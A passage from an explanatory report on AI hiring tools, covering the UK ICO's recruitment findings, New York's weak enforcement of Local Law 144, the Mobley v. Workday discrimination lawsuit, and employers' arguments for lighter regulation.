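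Of the safeguards people ask for, employers came closest to providing an appeal. The ICO found that many already had standard procedures for contesting a recruitment decision and bringing in a person. But only a few regularly reviewed their results for bias and made sure that the developer had tested the tool. Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* reports that the ICO expects monthly bias reviews, whereas New York's audit is annual.

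These findings probably don't exaggerate how often employers get the law wrong, because employers with something to hide had little reason to volunteer. But the ICO approached organisations it thought likely to be automating, and it did not carry out a formal audit or examine what happened to applicants. The report is good evidence that safeguards are missing, but we can't tell from it how many people the tools wrongly rejected.

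In a survey cited by the ICO, 37% of 1,000 British HR and recruitment staff told Zinc, a background-checking company, that they automated rejections entirely. In the government's survey, only 5% of businesses using AI reported any automated decisions.

The ICO wrote to the 16 organisations it thought were probably making automated decisions, and they committed to act on its recommendations, according to Guildwise HQ's *Where a small business should stop automating* (2026). *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, calls the ICO's report a strong signal that enforcement may follow.

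### Two complaints in two years

New York's experience suggests that a legal duty achieves little if nobody checks compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city enforced Local Law 144. The city's enforcement department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, but state auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. One company can commit several violations, so the 17 may involve fewer than 17 companies.

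The city had relied heavily on complaints and received only two in two years. This is probably because applicants didn't know that AI had assessed them, rather than because employers were obeying the law. Applicants would learn about the AI from the required notice, so without it they wouldn't know to complain that it was missing. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), similarly reports that the department had particular trouble detecting violations when employers neither disclosed AI nor published an audit.

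Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and reviewed bias audits inadequately. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), so better enforcement could quickly make complying cheaper than breaking the law.

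Better enforcement would not fix the audits themselves, since pooled results can still hide racial gaps in particular jobs, as Bommasani and colleagues found.

### Mobley v. Workday

An American lawsuit may settle who is responsible when an AI hiring tool disadvantages a group. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, as Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, which the plaintiffs argue could have revealed his race. Karvonen and Marks found that language models can pick up such clues, although the bias in their tests favoured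 Black candidates.

Workday doesn't employ the recruiters, so Mobley first had to show that he could sue it. The court accepted that Workday could count as an "agent" of the employers because the employers had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it. According to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, this ruling depended heavily on how much the software appeared to decide. The judge rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate, but let Mobley argue that its tools had a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantaged protected groups, regardless of intent.

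In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim, though the legal standard for this step is low (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). More than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 the judge also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people based on signs such as employment gaps, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

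The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue as a group. The plaintiffs asked for a class action on 14 September 2026, and on 10 November Workday opposed the request and also asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

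Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. That may be true. The plaintiffs' declarations concern about 600 employers, and Workday says only 112 of them had switched on any of the three features in dispute. But applicants can't see which features an employer has switched on. If employers had to tell applicants when AI scored them, many of these people would know whether they belonged in the case.

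The company also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, whether or not the employer had switched on the features. This is weak evidence that the tools are harmless, because most applicants to any employer are rejected or hear nothing. Finding discrimination would require comparing rejection rates between age groups, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include ages.

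Workday mainly argues that it "made none of the decisions" and that its customers decide whom to reject. Many British employers also believe that their managers decide, yet the ICO found that low scores were often enough to end an application. If American employers behave the same way, a vendor can truthfully describe its tool as advisory while the tool's scores determine who gets rejected.

Private lawsuits matter more in the United States because the federal government is doing little. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against workplace discrimination, filed a brief supporting Mobley. But Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the commission had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI. In April 2025 the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, such as Mobley's.

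### The case for lighter rules

Employers' best argument against having a person review every application is the number they receive. The plaintiffs in the Workday case cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting system in 2024 and made 27 million job offers, about one for every 13 applications. If a person spent five minutes on each application, the reviews would take about 30 million hours a year, the work of some 16,500 full-time recruiters.

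Reading every application looks expensive but possible for a typical organisation. Divided among the more than 11,500 organisations that use Workday's software, the work would require about one and a half recruiters each. The true figure is higher for those that use Workday's recruiting system, since not all of its customers do, and very large employers would need many more recruiters.

The ICO, the British regulator, accepts much of the case for automation. It says tools can process large numbers of applications consistently and quickly, and that removing unnecessary burdens on organisations is one of its guiding principles. Employers told it that automation had cut hiring time, improved the quality of the candidates who reached the final stages and helped them keep staff. These are employers' impressions, without a comparison group, and they do not show that rejected applicants were treated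 better. The argument from consistency is also weaker when a manager reviews only the high-scoring candidates.

Another argument is that complying with many different laws is costly. A company that hires across the United States has to follow rules with different definitions and start dates. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of HR, calls them an "increasingly inconsistent state-level patchwork" in *Connecticut's New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice*. Small employers may suffer most, because learning the rules takes about as long for a firm that hires five people as for one that hires 5,000.

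Critics made similar complaints about Colorado's 2024 law. Byte Back (2026) summarises these as broad scope, potential burdens on business and uncertainty about how to comply. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) suggests that strong opposition from industry and the Trump administration may also be influencing states. The repeal therefore doesn't prove that the original law, which was never tested in practice, was unworkable.

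The EU had a more practical reason for delay. ActuIA's *HR Tools and Artificial Intelligence* reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had named the authority that would enforce the AI Act. Employers could reasonably object to following detailed rules before most countries had anyone to answer questions about them. That justifies the delay, and the EU kept the main requirements.

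Supporters of lighter rules also want room to improve the tools. Hiring software changes quickly, and the racial gap that Gao and colleagues found in a 2023 language model had disappeared or reversed in later models. A law that required official approval for every update could keep employers on a worse version. But rapid change is also a reason to test more often, because last year's audit may cover a model the employer no longer uses.

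The case for lighter rules is stronger for some safeguards than for others. Requiring a person to read every application would use up most of the time that automation saves. Telling applicants that software will score them costs an employer almost nothing. Many of the employers the ICO spoke to already had a procedure for contesting decisions, which they could extend to automated rejections.
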